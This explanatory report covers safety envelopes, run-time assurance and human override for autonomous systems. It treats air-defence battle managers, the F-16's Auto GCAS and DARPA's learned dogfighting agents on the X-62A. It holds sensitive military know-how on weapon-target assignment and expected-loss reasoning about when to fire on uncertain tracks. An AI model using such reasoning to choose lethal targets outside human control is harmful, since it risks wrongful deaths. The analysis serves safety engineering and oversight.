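# Safety envelopes and human override for autonomous battle managers

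## What a battle manager does, and the two safeguards around it

A battle manager is the person or software that decides which threats or tasks a military force deals with, which weapons, sensors and units it uses, and in what order it acts. In *JP 3-01*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for countering aircraft and missiles, battle management includes watching the fight in near real time and directing it within the scope of a senior commander's orders.

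Software has done parts of this job for decades by following rules that engineers wrote. Developers are now training software to produce the plan itself. This report calls such software a learned planner. Its choices come from a trained model, and no engineer wrote down the reasons for them. It can have two safeguards. A safety envelope is a set of limits, fixed outside the planner, that its actions may not cross. An override path is everything between a person's decision to intervene and the effect of that decision, including the display, the control, the communications link and the weapon.

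### From a radar track to an order to fire

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a radar guarding an air base picks up four new objects, and software turns the returns from each into a track, a running record of its position, speed and heading. Three of the objects are slow and look like small attack drones. The fourth is low and fast. It is 20 kilometres away and flying at 250 metres per second, so it will reach the runway in 80 seconds. It could be a cruise missile or one of the base's own jets returning with a broken radio.

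Operators and software first try to identify each track, for example by checking it against flight plans and electronic identification signals. Then they rank the threats. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) lists some ranking rules that real systems commonly use. One takes the nearest threat first, another gives more weight to threats heading for valuable places, and a third computes an urgency score from the distance to impact and the value at stake. These rules can produce different rankings. For example, a drone close to an empty hangar ranks first under the nearest-first rule but may rank last under a rule that counts what it could destroy.

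The battle manager then pairs weapons with targets, a task researchers call the weapon-target assignment problem. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) describes it as allocating a set of interceptors to a set of incoming threats under operational, geometric and time constraints. The problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case exactly in a practical time. Engineers therefore often use good approximations.

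The pairings depend on one another. Suppose each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of success, the fast track threatens damage worth 10, and a drone threatens damage worth 4. The first interceptor sent at the fast track cuts the expected damage by 7. A second one cuts it by only 2.1 more, because it matters only if the first misses. Sending the second at the drone instead would cut the expected damage by 2.8. Real cases are harder because the targets move and an interceptor fired now won't be available for the next raid.

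Finally, someone gives the order to engage, and after the shot the crew or the software checks whether it worked. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a US Naval Postgraduate School study, divides the whole sequence into sensing, communicating, engaging and assessing the kill.

Software already helps with each of these steps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe automated aids that manage sensors and pair weapons with targets, so that operators can "manage by exception", stepping in only when something looks wrong. They add that these systems are "not infallible" and that operators must use judgment to avoid hitting friendly forces. A person usually gives the order to fire, although some air-defence systems can detect and engage targets automatically when there are too many to handle one at a time.

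### Decision support, automated engagement and learned planners

Decision support means software recommends and a person decides. Automated engagement means the system fires by itself once someone has switched it on. Neither requires a trained model. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* gives the example of Phalanx and Goalkeeper, ship-mounted guns that date from the 1970s and contain no AI. Once a crew activates them, they operate under human supervision, searching for, tracking and shooting at anything that matches a preset profile, such as a range of speeds and angles of approach.

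The word "learned" describes where the plan came from. A learned planner can be part of an advisory tool or control an automatic weapon. Palmas presents one such planner as decision support for a human operator or a downstream controller. It uses four weapons to defend three zones of different value against 50 simulated drones. At each step it chooses one target for each weapon, which makes 6.25 million possible combinations. It learned which combinations were good by practising for 80 million steps in simulation. Whenever a drone got through, it lost points in proportion to the drone's explosive power and the value of the zone it hit. Across hundreds of simulated attacks, it allowed less damage on average than a handwritten set of rules.

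That is good evidence that learning can improve the ranking and pairing of threats, but much weaker evidence about safety. Every drone in the simulation is hostile, so the planner never has to tell a cruise missile from a returning jet. The attackers follow precomputed paths and do not adapt to the defence. The scoring has no penalty for hitting a friendly aircraft, and the planner cannot hold fire because it must pick a target for every weapon at every step. A planner trained this way could be very good at its task and still have learned nothing about when not to shoot, so those limits would have to come from outside it.

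Other designs use different kinds of model. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, for instance, proposes a large language model for the same assignment problem. A battle manager needs outside limits whichever kind of model makes the plan.

### Limits fixed in advance

Air defence used something like a safety envelope long before it used machine-learned planners. US commanders set a weapons control status for a given area and time. Under "weapons free", units may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, they may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a higher commander's order. The same idea applied to software would let a planner propose any weapon-target pairing, while a separate check rejected those that the current status did not allow.

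Such a check can only test what it can measure. Operators set the speed and angle limits on guns like Phalanx, but Schraagen points out that these guns will also destroy a friendly target that fits the profile. A "weapons tight" rule has a similar weakness because it relies on correct identification. If the base's radar crew has wrongly labelled the returning jet as hostile, the envelope permits the shot, and a person who sees the same label on a screen may well approve it too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once.

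Designers can make an envelope more conservative by counting doubtful cases as unsafe, but it will then also stop some shots that should have gone ahead.

### In the loop and on the loop

The override path can put a human in the loop, where the system acts only after a person approves, or on the loop, where it acts unless a person stops it in time. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches these to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons.

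The practical difference is that if the operator does not respond, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, while one with a human on the loop does. The operator may be busy or unsure, or an enemy may have jammed the link.

The arrangement depends partly on policy as well as engineering. According to Just Security, the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still make the final call on each target. A change in orders could therefore move the same drone from one arrangement to the other.

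An override also has to reach the weapon in time. US doctrine has separate orders for stopping fire. "Cease fire" stops the firing sequence against a target but lets missiles already in the air continue to intercept. "Hold fire" is an emergency order under which crews must also stop missiles in flight, if that is technically possible. If it isn't, the operator can override only before launch. Changes to the envelope can also be slow. US forces generally pass a new weapons control status by voice and text chat, not over the data links that carry tracks between units, so people have to hear or read the change and then act on it.

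### Why holding fire is not a safe default

Any system that can block a planner's choice needs a backup action to take instead. For an aircraft heading towards the ground, the backup action is usually to climb. Climbing may spoil a manoeuvre, but it seldom creates a danger as great as the one it removes. That is one reason run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor blocks or replaces a complex controller's unsafe commands, has worked well on aircraft such as the F-16.

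A battle manager has no safe default action comparable to an aircraft climbing away. Holding fire on the fast track spares a pilot if the track is a jet, but people on the base may die if it is a cruise missile. Cruz and colleagues treat both an attack that gets through and an attack on something that was not hostile as hazards, and in their ship-defence scenario they trace both to bad training data.

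Let *p* be the probability that the track is hostile, *A* the loss if a hostile track gets through, and *F* the loss from shooting down a friendly aircraft. If an interceptor is equally likely to hit either one, firing gives the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*A* + *F*). The threshold is one half if the two losses are equal. If *A* is four times *F*, the threshold drops to one fifth, and a rule that minimizes expected loss can recommend firing at a track that is probably friendly.

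No air force should run its defences on that formula, because it ignores the law, the need to save interceptors for later and the chance to wait for a better look. But it shows that someone has to decide how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other, and that a more conservative envelope does not avoid the decision. US doctrine makes this decision by category. "Weapons tight" allows fire only at targets identified as hostile, however much is at stake, while for cruise and ballistic missiles the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise that the rules should normally allow immediate engagement.

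*Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) adds constraints to standard assignment models to limit the risk of missing the targets or losing the protected site. A battle manager's safety envelope arguably needs a similar limit in addition to its limit on wrongful shots. But with 80 seconds left and an unidentified track, there may be no action that satisfies both limits.

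The other obvious backup action is to ask a person, but the fast track comes 2.5 kilometres closer for every ten seconds spent waiting for an answer. The person may also be poorly prepared to answer. Schraagen cites a well-known finding in human-factors research that the better the automation is, the less able people are to take over from it when they need to. Falling back on a simple rule, such as shooting at the nearest threat, avoids the wait but gives up the better planning that was the reason for using a learned planner.

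### What is in service today

Most systems now in service either follow written rules or give advice. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, describes Ukraine's Delta, which combines feeds from drones, satellites and other sensors and helps keep drone operations from interfering with one another. CSIS expects such software to make autonomous decisions from detection to the choice of weapon "eventually". The Pentagon's Agent Network, announced in June 2026, is meant to analyse data and recommend courses of action while people supervise, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

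A Pentagon official said the same month that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, includes this statement and also reports that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April. The revised doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop and anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, which would be human on the loop.

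Some weapons may already go further, such as Russia's V2U attack drone, which can reportedly find, choose and strike a target without an operator. CSIS is inconsistent about whether anyone has fielded this kind of full autonomy. A drone that picks its own target still has a narrower job than a battle manager, which has to divide many weapons among many threats.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a learned controller together with a human override in simulation. Trained agents fly drones to protect an airport, and a human operator can take control of one or several of them at any time. The agents then use the operator's actions as examples to learn from.

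No public test has yet measured a learned planner, a safety envelope and an override path working together in a fielded battle manager, so the evidence has to come from cases that each cover part of the problem. Of these parts, engineers best understand the safety envelope around a single aircraft.

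## Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that takes control of a fighter jet about to hit the ground and pulls it up. The US Air Force has used it on F-16s since late 2014. It is an example of run-time assurance and contains no machine learning. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes an arrangement in which a person flies the mission while a much simpler automatic system monitors the aircraft and steps in to avoid a collision.

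Automatic ground collision avoidance prevents "controlled flight into terrain", in which the crew flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. In *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer Lockheed Martin cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. They can happen when a pilot blacks out in a hard turn, loses track of which way is up or concentrates on a target for too long. According to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), older systems have not ended these crashes because they sound a warning and rely on the pilot to respond.

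### A save over Arizona

The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with a student pilot who blacked out in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g over the Arizona desert. The turn became a dive, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" as the student passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. A recorded voice in the cockpit called out the altitude and then told the student to pull up. At about the time of the third radio call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

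The instructor was in effect trying to override the student. The instructor saw the danger, made the right decision and had a working radio, but only the student could move the stick. An override path is useless if its last step fails. It also needs time, and judging by the jet's average rate of descent, only about four seconds passed between the first call and the third.

### How the monitor and the backup fit together

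In a run-time assurance system, a primary controller does the main job, though engineers may be unable to verify it fully. On the F-16, the primary controller is the pilot. A monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to leave safe conditions. A backup controller always has a simple recovery ready, and a switch determines which controller's command reaches the aircraft.

The F-16's software predicts the path the jet would follow if an automatic recovery began immediately, and compares that path with a stored profile of the terrain. According to Edwards AFB, the California base where the Air Force tested the system, the recovery starts as soon as the predicted path touches the profile. The jet rolls upright and pulls about 5 g until it is clear of the terrain.

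The monitor makes the same calculation whether the pilot has blacked out or is diving to attack a target on the ground. Keeping the monitor separate from the primary controller also makes run-time assurance attractive for AI, because engineers can retrain or replace the controller without verifying the safety layer again, and the layer does not become harder to verify as the controller becomes more complex. That matters because commercial aviation requires evidence of safety for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, and nobody can test a neural network for that long. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers.

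Hobbs and colleagues warn that designers still need some confidence in the primary controller. They add that if a simple controller that can be tested exhaustively would do the job, designers should use that instead, because a safety layer adds cost, more parts that can fail and more openings for a cyberattack.

### The last moment to pull up

A safety envelope has to keep the aircraft in conditions from which it can still recover, because an aircraft that has not hit the ground may already be unable to avoid it. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but cannot brake in time.

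Engineers call those conditions the safe set and write it as *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. The state of the aircraft, including its height and rate of descent, is *x*, and the function *h* measures how much room is left. It is positive while room remains, zero at the last moment when a recovery would work, and negative after that.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second over flat ground. After the software commands a recovery, half a second passes before the aircraft responds. It then accelerates upwards at 30 metres per second squared, a little less than a 5 g pull would give it in level flight. It loses 100 × 0.5 = 50 metres during the delay and another 100² ÷ (2 × 30) ≈ 167 metres before it levels off. The total is about 217 metres, and the whole recovery takes 3.8 seconds. In general,

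*h* = *z* − *vτ* − *v*² ÷ 2*a*

where *z* is the height above the ground, *v* the rate of descent, *τ* the delay and *a* the upward acceleration. At 300 metres, *h* is 83 metres. At 200 metres it is −17, and the aircraft will hit the ground even if the recovery starts at once. Because the formula contains the square of the speed, fast dives need far more room. At 270 metres per second, which is close to the Arizona student's average rate of fall, the same aircraft would lose about 1,350 metres.

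The safe set is forward invariant, meaning that the backup controller can keep the aircraft inside it. An aircraft that begins its recovery in time reaches level flight above the ground and can stay there. As long as the software keeps the aircraft inside the safe set, a working recovery is always available.

A formula like this is enough for flat ground, but real terrain has ridges and valleys. Auto GCAS therefore simulates the recovery in flight instead of looking up a boundary calculated beforehand. Simulation works better when the surroundings change, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they run. With either method, the guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the aircraft is. Engineers can allow for wind and other disturbances by bounding them and requiring the recovery to work for every disturbance within those bounds.

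### Switching to the backup

Auto GCAS uses a design called the Simplex architecture, in which the backup completely replaces the primary controller when necessary. In its basic form, the software works out where the primary controller's command would take the aircraft one step later:

- If *h* ≥ 0 in that next state, the primary controller's command goes through unchanged.
- If *h* < 0 in that next state, the backup controller's command replaces it.

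Suppose the software checks ten times a second and the aircraft in the example is at 230 metres, still descending at 100 metres per second. The next step takes it to 220 metres, where *h* is about 3, so the dive continues. Another step would take it to 210 metres, where *h* is about −7, so the backup takes over at 220 metres and the aircraft levels off about 3 metres above the ground. The rule works however bad the primary controller is, because the software accepts a command only if the backup could still recover afterwards.

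Auto GCAS keeps control until the jet is on a course that clears the ground. If it returned control to the pilot as soon as the danger eased, it might have to take over again a moment later, and abrupt switching can wear out the machinery that moves the control surfaces.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) presents a method that doesn't need a verified backup controller. The backup proposes recovery plans, and a monitor simulates each one to check that it is safe. If a new plan fails the check, the aircraft follows the last plan that passed. Safety therefore depends on the monitor's predictions. In simulations of groups of F-16s, the system avoided collisions even though both the primary and backup controllers were faulty.

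### Changing a command as little as possible

A Simplex system either leaves the pilot's command alone or replaces it. A barrier-function filter makes smaller corrections. It looks for the command *u* that is closest to the primary controller's command and still satisfies a safety condition:

minimize ‖*u* − *u*<sub>primary</sub>‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* + *γh* ≥ 0

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the remaining room changes under command *u*, and *γ* is a positive number that the designer chooses. (Hobbs and colleagues allow a more general function in place of *γh*.) The condition lets the aircraft use up room quickly when *h* is large, more slowly as *h* shrinks, and not at all when *h* reaches zero.

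Ignoring the half-second delay, the condition for the diving aircraft becomes *u* ≥ *a*(1 − *γh* ÷ *v*), where *u* is the upward acceleration. If *γ* is 0.5 per second and the aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second, the filter requires no pull with 200 metres of room left, 15 metres per second squared with 100 metres left, and the full 30 with none left. At 100 metres, the filter adds a pull of 15 if the pilot is still diving straight down, and changes nothing if the pilot is already pulling at 20.

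At that point a Simplex system would not yet have intervened, and it would later have commanded the full pull at once. The filter intervenes sooner and more gently, though a larger *γ* delays its action and makes it sharper. In a simulation of a vehicle approaching an obstacle, Hobbs and colleagues found that barrier filters were slightly more conservative than Simplex switching.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of a related filter on the X-62, a modified F-16, in September 2024. The filter predicts where a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, would take the jet. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup's, and the backup's share rises smoothly to 100 percent at the edge of the safe set. Mixing the commands avoids the minimization above, which is hard to solve quickly with a detailed aircraft model, but the correction may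 be larger than necessary.

The test pilots tried to break the limits. In one test, a pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the filter kept the jet between them. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests, flown over five flights, as successes. In the test of a 4 g limit, however, the jet briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g, although their model predicts no overshoot. The error was harmless, but it shows that the mathematical guarantee applies to the model, which the real aircraft matches only approximately.

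### Margins and nuisance interventions

An aircraft that recovers at exactly *h* = 0 scrapes the ground, with no allowance for errors in the map or a weaker pull than expected. If the aircraft in the example could manage only 25 metres per second squared instead of 30, it would need 250 metres to recover instead of 217. Designers therefore add a buffer so that the recovery starts earlier. But a larger buffer makes the software more likely to take over from a pilot who was about to pull up anyway.

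In a 1995 study, Auto GCAS researchers asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds and dive angles and start an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The pilots then rated the timing and how anxious they had felt. For each recovery, the researchers measured how much longer the pilot could have waited and still avoided the ground. They decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then.

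In the example, 1.5 seconds corresponds to 150 metres, so the software can start a recovery anywhere below about 367 metres without being a nuisance. Suppose alert pilots make 100 practice dives at the same speed. They start pulling out at heights spread evenly between 367 and 567 metres and pull as hard as the software would, so none of them is in danger.

| Buffer (m) | Height at which the software intervenes (m) | Time to spare (s) | Nuisance interventions in 100 dives |
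|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 217 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 267 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 150 | 367 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 200 | 417 | 2.0 | 25 |
| 250 | 467 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 350 | 567 | 3.5 | 100 |

The first 150 metres of buffer interrupt no safe dives, and they cover both the weaker pull and a 100-metre error in the terrain map. Each further 50 metres interrupts another 25 dives. Real pilots would not be so evenly spread, but if poor sensors or maps require a large buffer, the software will still often interrupt people who are flying safely.

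Those interruptions can make flying less safe if they lead pilots to turn the system off. One pilot in a study of Auto GCAS said a single false recovery would probably have that effect. Suppose a larger buffer raised the share of crashes the software could prevent from 95 to 98 percent, but the extra interruptions led a tenth of pilots to switch it off. The software would then prevent about 88 percent of crashes.

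### Why preventing collisions came last

The engineers who developed Auto GCAS required it, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

"Do no harm" covers cases in which an automatic pull-up would itself be dangerous. For example, the software must not start one during aerial refuelling or when the jet is flying too slowly. It must also stay inactive if a system it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit might cause it to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says the collision avoidance system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. To avoid interfering, the software must not act during landings, and the terrain data must be accurate enough to prevent nuisance interventions.

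Under the same requirements, the pilot can override the software by interrupting a recovery, starting one manually or turning the system off. The pilot can also choose between a normal mode and a minimum mode, which uses smaller buffers for low flying and gives less protection. Hobbs and colleagues say the off switch helped pilots trust the system. The switch also made it possible to lose the protection by accident. Edwards AFB reports that one squadron's pilot checklist includes making sure the system is on.

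The pilot is on the loop during a recovery, but a recovery lasts only a few seconds, so the pilot makes more considered decisions beforehand, when choosing a mode or deciding whether to leave the system on. The pilot's override acts on the safety layer, whereas an operator's most important override in an automated battle manager would act on the planner. The F-16 example does not show whether the operator should also be able to switch off the envelope.

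### The record so far

Before the system entered service, the Air Force Research Laboratory's tests included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*. If those recoveries were a fair sample of the ones pilots would need, we can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one recovery in 550 would fail. That is strong evidence for an emergency system, but far from proof at the one-in-a-billion level. Using a single, fixed recovery manoeuvre helps because engineers can analyse it thoroughly as well as test it.

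By 2016 the software was on more than 600 F-16s, and the Arizona save was its fourth, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the head of the company's Israeli subsidiary has since credited it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. An undated Air Force page, AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 12 pilots and 11 F-16s. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also credits the technology with saving three F-22s.

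The organisations that keep the count have an interest in the system's success, but a case like the Arizona dive is hard to dismiss. The total excludes unnecessary recoveries, crashes the software failed to prevent and flights with the system off, so it cannot be turned into a success rate. The laboratory's statement that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain describes the system's potential.

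Some F-16 fleets are still waiting for the system. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up installation. In October, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) that the Americans had released new flight-control software in July and that the two sides were testing it.

### The ASTM F3269 standard

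ASTM International, a standards body, turned the Simplex idea into F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* describes the 2021 edition, F3269-21, and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance. The standard sets out an architecture in which monitors watch a complex function that engineers cannot fully verify, and a switch can hand control to one or more recovery functions. Supporters of this approach base most of the safety argument on the monitors, recovery functions and switch, which are simple enough to check. Hobbs and colleagues say the 2021 edition also opens the way to filters that adjust commands instead of replacing them.

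An aircraft built this way might have one recovery for terrain, another for nearby aircraft and a third for closed airspace, and two of them could call for different manoeuvres at the same moment. A single system that looks for a manoeuvre satisfying every limit performs better but costs much more to develop. Another option is to keep the recoveries separate and deal with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. An aircraft might then climb away from a hillside into closed airspace, which is easy to defend because hitting the hill is almost always worse. For a battle manager, choosing between letting a missile through and hitting a friendly aircraft is much harder, and an architecture for switching between recoveries does not determine which danger should come first.

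### Where the method breaks down for weapon allocation

Hobbs and colleagues describe a design for unmanned aircraft with safety layers at several levels, from basic stability up to mission planning, where a monitor checks how the system allocates tasks. Some of these checks would suit a battle manager well. Software can calculate whether an aircraft has enough fuel for a task, whether its route enters closed airspace or whether two aircraft are likely to collide. These limits are easier to set than limits on what to shoot at, because they depend on physics that engineers understand.

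Unlike the ground, an enemy may move, disguise itself and react to the pilot. A battle manager also needs to know what a track is, which no sensor measures as directly as height. A buffer can absorb an error of 100 metres, but it cannot correct a wrong identification. The usual way to handle uncertainty is to require an action that is safe in every possible case, but there may be no such action when an unidentified track could be either a hostile missile or a friendly jet.

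The fast track in the air-base example is 20 kilometres from the runway and moving at 250 metres per second, so it will be 5 kilometres away in 60 seconds. If the defenders must hit it by then and an interceptor takes 12 seconds to reach it after the order to fire, they have 48 seconds to decide. Software can calculate this deadline much as Auto GCAS calculates the last moment to pull up. Until the deadline, the defenders can wait and still choose whether to fire. After it, a filter has no action available that is safe whether the track is a missile or a jet.

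Hobbs and colleagues also say a safety layer must never choose an action that leaves it with no safe action later. A pull-up meets that condition because it ends in level flight, which the pilot can continue. An air-defence system may be unable to meet it against a large enough raid. The black-box version of Simplex would not solve this, because its monitor has to predict that a plan will remain safe, which in air defence depends on what the enemy does.

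Barrier filters are also harder to apply to weapon allocation, because they can make a pilot pull a little harder, but a battle manager must either launch an interceptor or not. A filter would have to find the permitted plan closest to the planner's original choice, and someone would have to define "closest". It could mean the plan with the fewest changed pairings or the one with the smallest increase in expected damage, and these may be different plans. Rejecting a forbidden pairing is easier, but it may leave a threat with no weapon assigned.

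When Auto GCAS loses a sensor or another system it depends on, it stays inactive and leaves a trained pilot in control. If the safety layer around a learned planner also went inactive, the planner would keep running without a safety envelope. The layer would have to stop the planner and hand control to a person or a simpler set of rules. A person taking over would need enough time and information to do so.

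The Simplex guarantee holds for any primary controller, so replacing the human pilot with a learned controller does not by itself invalidate it, but it could change how often the safety layer has to act. Pilots want to avoid the ground and rarely get close to the limit. A planner trained only to stop threats, like the one in Palmas's simulation, has no such incentive to stay away from limits on friendly fire. It might reach them constantly, which would make any gap in the envelope matter more. Engineers have already put learned controllers in the pilot's place on the X-62A, where the physics is well understood and a safety pilot can take over.

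## Learned air-combat agents on the X-62A test jet

Air Combat Evolution (ACE) is a programme of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, to develop software that can fly a fighter in close combat. The software agents learn in simulation and then fly the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. These flights are the clearest public test so far of learned software with both a safety envelope and human override.

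An ACE agent flies one aircraft against one opponent and is not a battle manager. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the agent dogfighting while the pilot handles "larger battle management tasks". The programme therefore tests how people can supervise a learned agent in a fast and dangerous task, but not whether an agent can choose targets for a whole force.

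### From simulated wins to a real fighter

In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which agents from several developers fought one another in simulated F-16s. The winning agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. Defense News reports that it won all five of its fights against human pilots. According to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, the agent came from Heron Systems, which the drone maker Shield AI bought the following year.

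Those agents had not yet learned the rules fighter pilots must follow, such as combat training rules, the zones where they may use weapons and the structural limits that keep them from breaking the jet. The score therefore shows how well an agent could fight without those rules. The developers added the structural limits before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Outsiders can't tell how much these limits reduced the agents' advantage. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, declined to give the results of the later dogfights against a real F-16 because they were classified.

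The agents learned by trial and error, much as Palmas's simulated air-defence planner did. They trained on what Hefron called "billions" of simulations, not on records of pilots' engagements. In the simulations, the software rewarded good actions and corrected bad ones.

In early December 2022, agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory flew the X-62A over several days. The opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot was on board. Hefron said the team met no major problems but found some differences from the simulations. Such differences are one reason not to rely on training alone, because an agent that stays within a limit in simulation may exceed it in an aircraft that responds a little differently.

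DARPA had planned to try the agents on smaller aircraft before moving to a full-sized fighter. Hefron said that using the X-62A let the programme skip that stage and saved a year or more.

More flights followed in April 2023, and in September the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacking and finished with nose-to-nose passes. In some engagements the X-62A started at a disadvantage. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which is probably their closing speed rather than the speed of either jet.

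### Which flights the count of 21 covers

Press accounts disagree about the programme's most quoted figure, its 21 test flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the agents flew 21 missions without dogfighting before the engagements with the F-16 began. If so, the 21 flights do not include the dogfights.

The official accounts, however, indicate that the 21 flights most likely included the dogfights. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) cites a defence department update that dates the flights from December 2022 to September 2023, the month of the dogfights. Defense News gives the same dates. The Air Force's own article, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), gives 21 as the total number of flights from the first installation of the agents to the dogfights. None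 of these accounts gives the number of flights that involved the crewed F-16.

Over the same 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Engineers loaded new versions of the agents from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes after it had taken off. Correcting agents this quickly is useful in a test programme, but it means the flights tested a changing system rather than a finished one.

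### Training rules, software limits and safety pilots

The agent's training was the first protection against dangerous manoeuvres. According to the defence department's update, the team developed ways to train agents to follow safety requirements and to test whether they did. The requirements covered collisions with the ground and other aircraft, the limits of the airframe, combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. Col. James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said live engagements began only after simulations showed the agents were routinely safe.

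Training an agent to stay within limits makes violations less likely, but it does not provide a safety envelope. The limits are part of the agent's learned behavior, and nothing in the training stops the agent if it exceeds them.

The X-62A's simulation system has a separate set of limits that confines experiments to a small part of what an F-16 can do, as Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) explain in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*. The system can monitor variables such as airspeed, g-force, roll rate and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). If an experimental controller breaks a limit, the system turns it off, and the safety pilot flies the jet as an ordinary F-16. The limits are tighter than the F-16's own, so the pilot has room to recover.

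These limits protect the airframe and the people in it. They do not check whether the agent has a clear avenue of fire or is inside a weapons engagement zone, and the official accounts describe no other monitor that does. Compliance with the rules most like those a battle manager would need therefore seems to have depended mainly on training and on the pilots.

The two pilots on board were on the loop and served as the last safeguard. They switched between agents to compare them and could disengage whichever agent was flying. Kohler reports that machine learning had been prohibited in such systems partly because they lacked this kind of independent control.

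A safety pilot in a close, high-speed pass has to act early, on a judgment of where the agent is heading, because an override at the closest point would have almost no effect. Two jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour cover 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. If they were on a collision course, a pilot who reacted in 0.3 seconds, in a jet that took another half second to respond, would have about a third of a second left. Pulling away at 30 metres per second squared for that long would move the jet less than 2 metres, far less than its wingspan. The real passes were planned, and the jets may never have been on such a course.

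Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, argued more generally in December 2023 that people can watch what an AI is doing in combat, but "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose". The best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to do anything, and software needs a tiny fraction of that. This is a strong argument against having a person approve each turn in a dogfight, but a much weaker one against having a person decide whether to start an engagement or fire a missile, since people can often make those decisions earlier and with more time.

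### What zero takeovers can show

Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they had not needed to take control in the earlier flights either.

Several agents flew a range of set-ups close to another aircraft, and none did anything that made a trained test pilot step in. This is evidence that a team can test learned agents in a dangerous task without an accident, which Hefron described as the purpose of the September flights.

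The 21 flights are much weaker evidence of how often an agent would need stopping. If they had been independent trials of the same software, with no takeovers, we could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 13 percent of such flights would need one. If seven of the 21 were dogfights, a number chosen for illustration, the upper limit for dogfights alone would be about 35 percent. Showing that fewer than one flight in a thousand needs a takeover would require about 3,000 flights without one. Because the software kept changing, even the 13 percent figure is optimistic.

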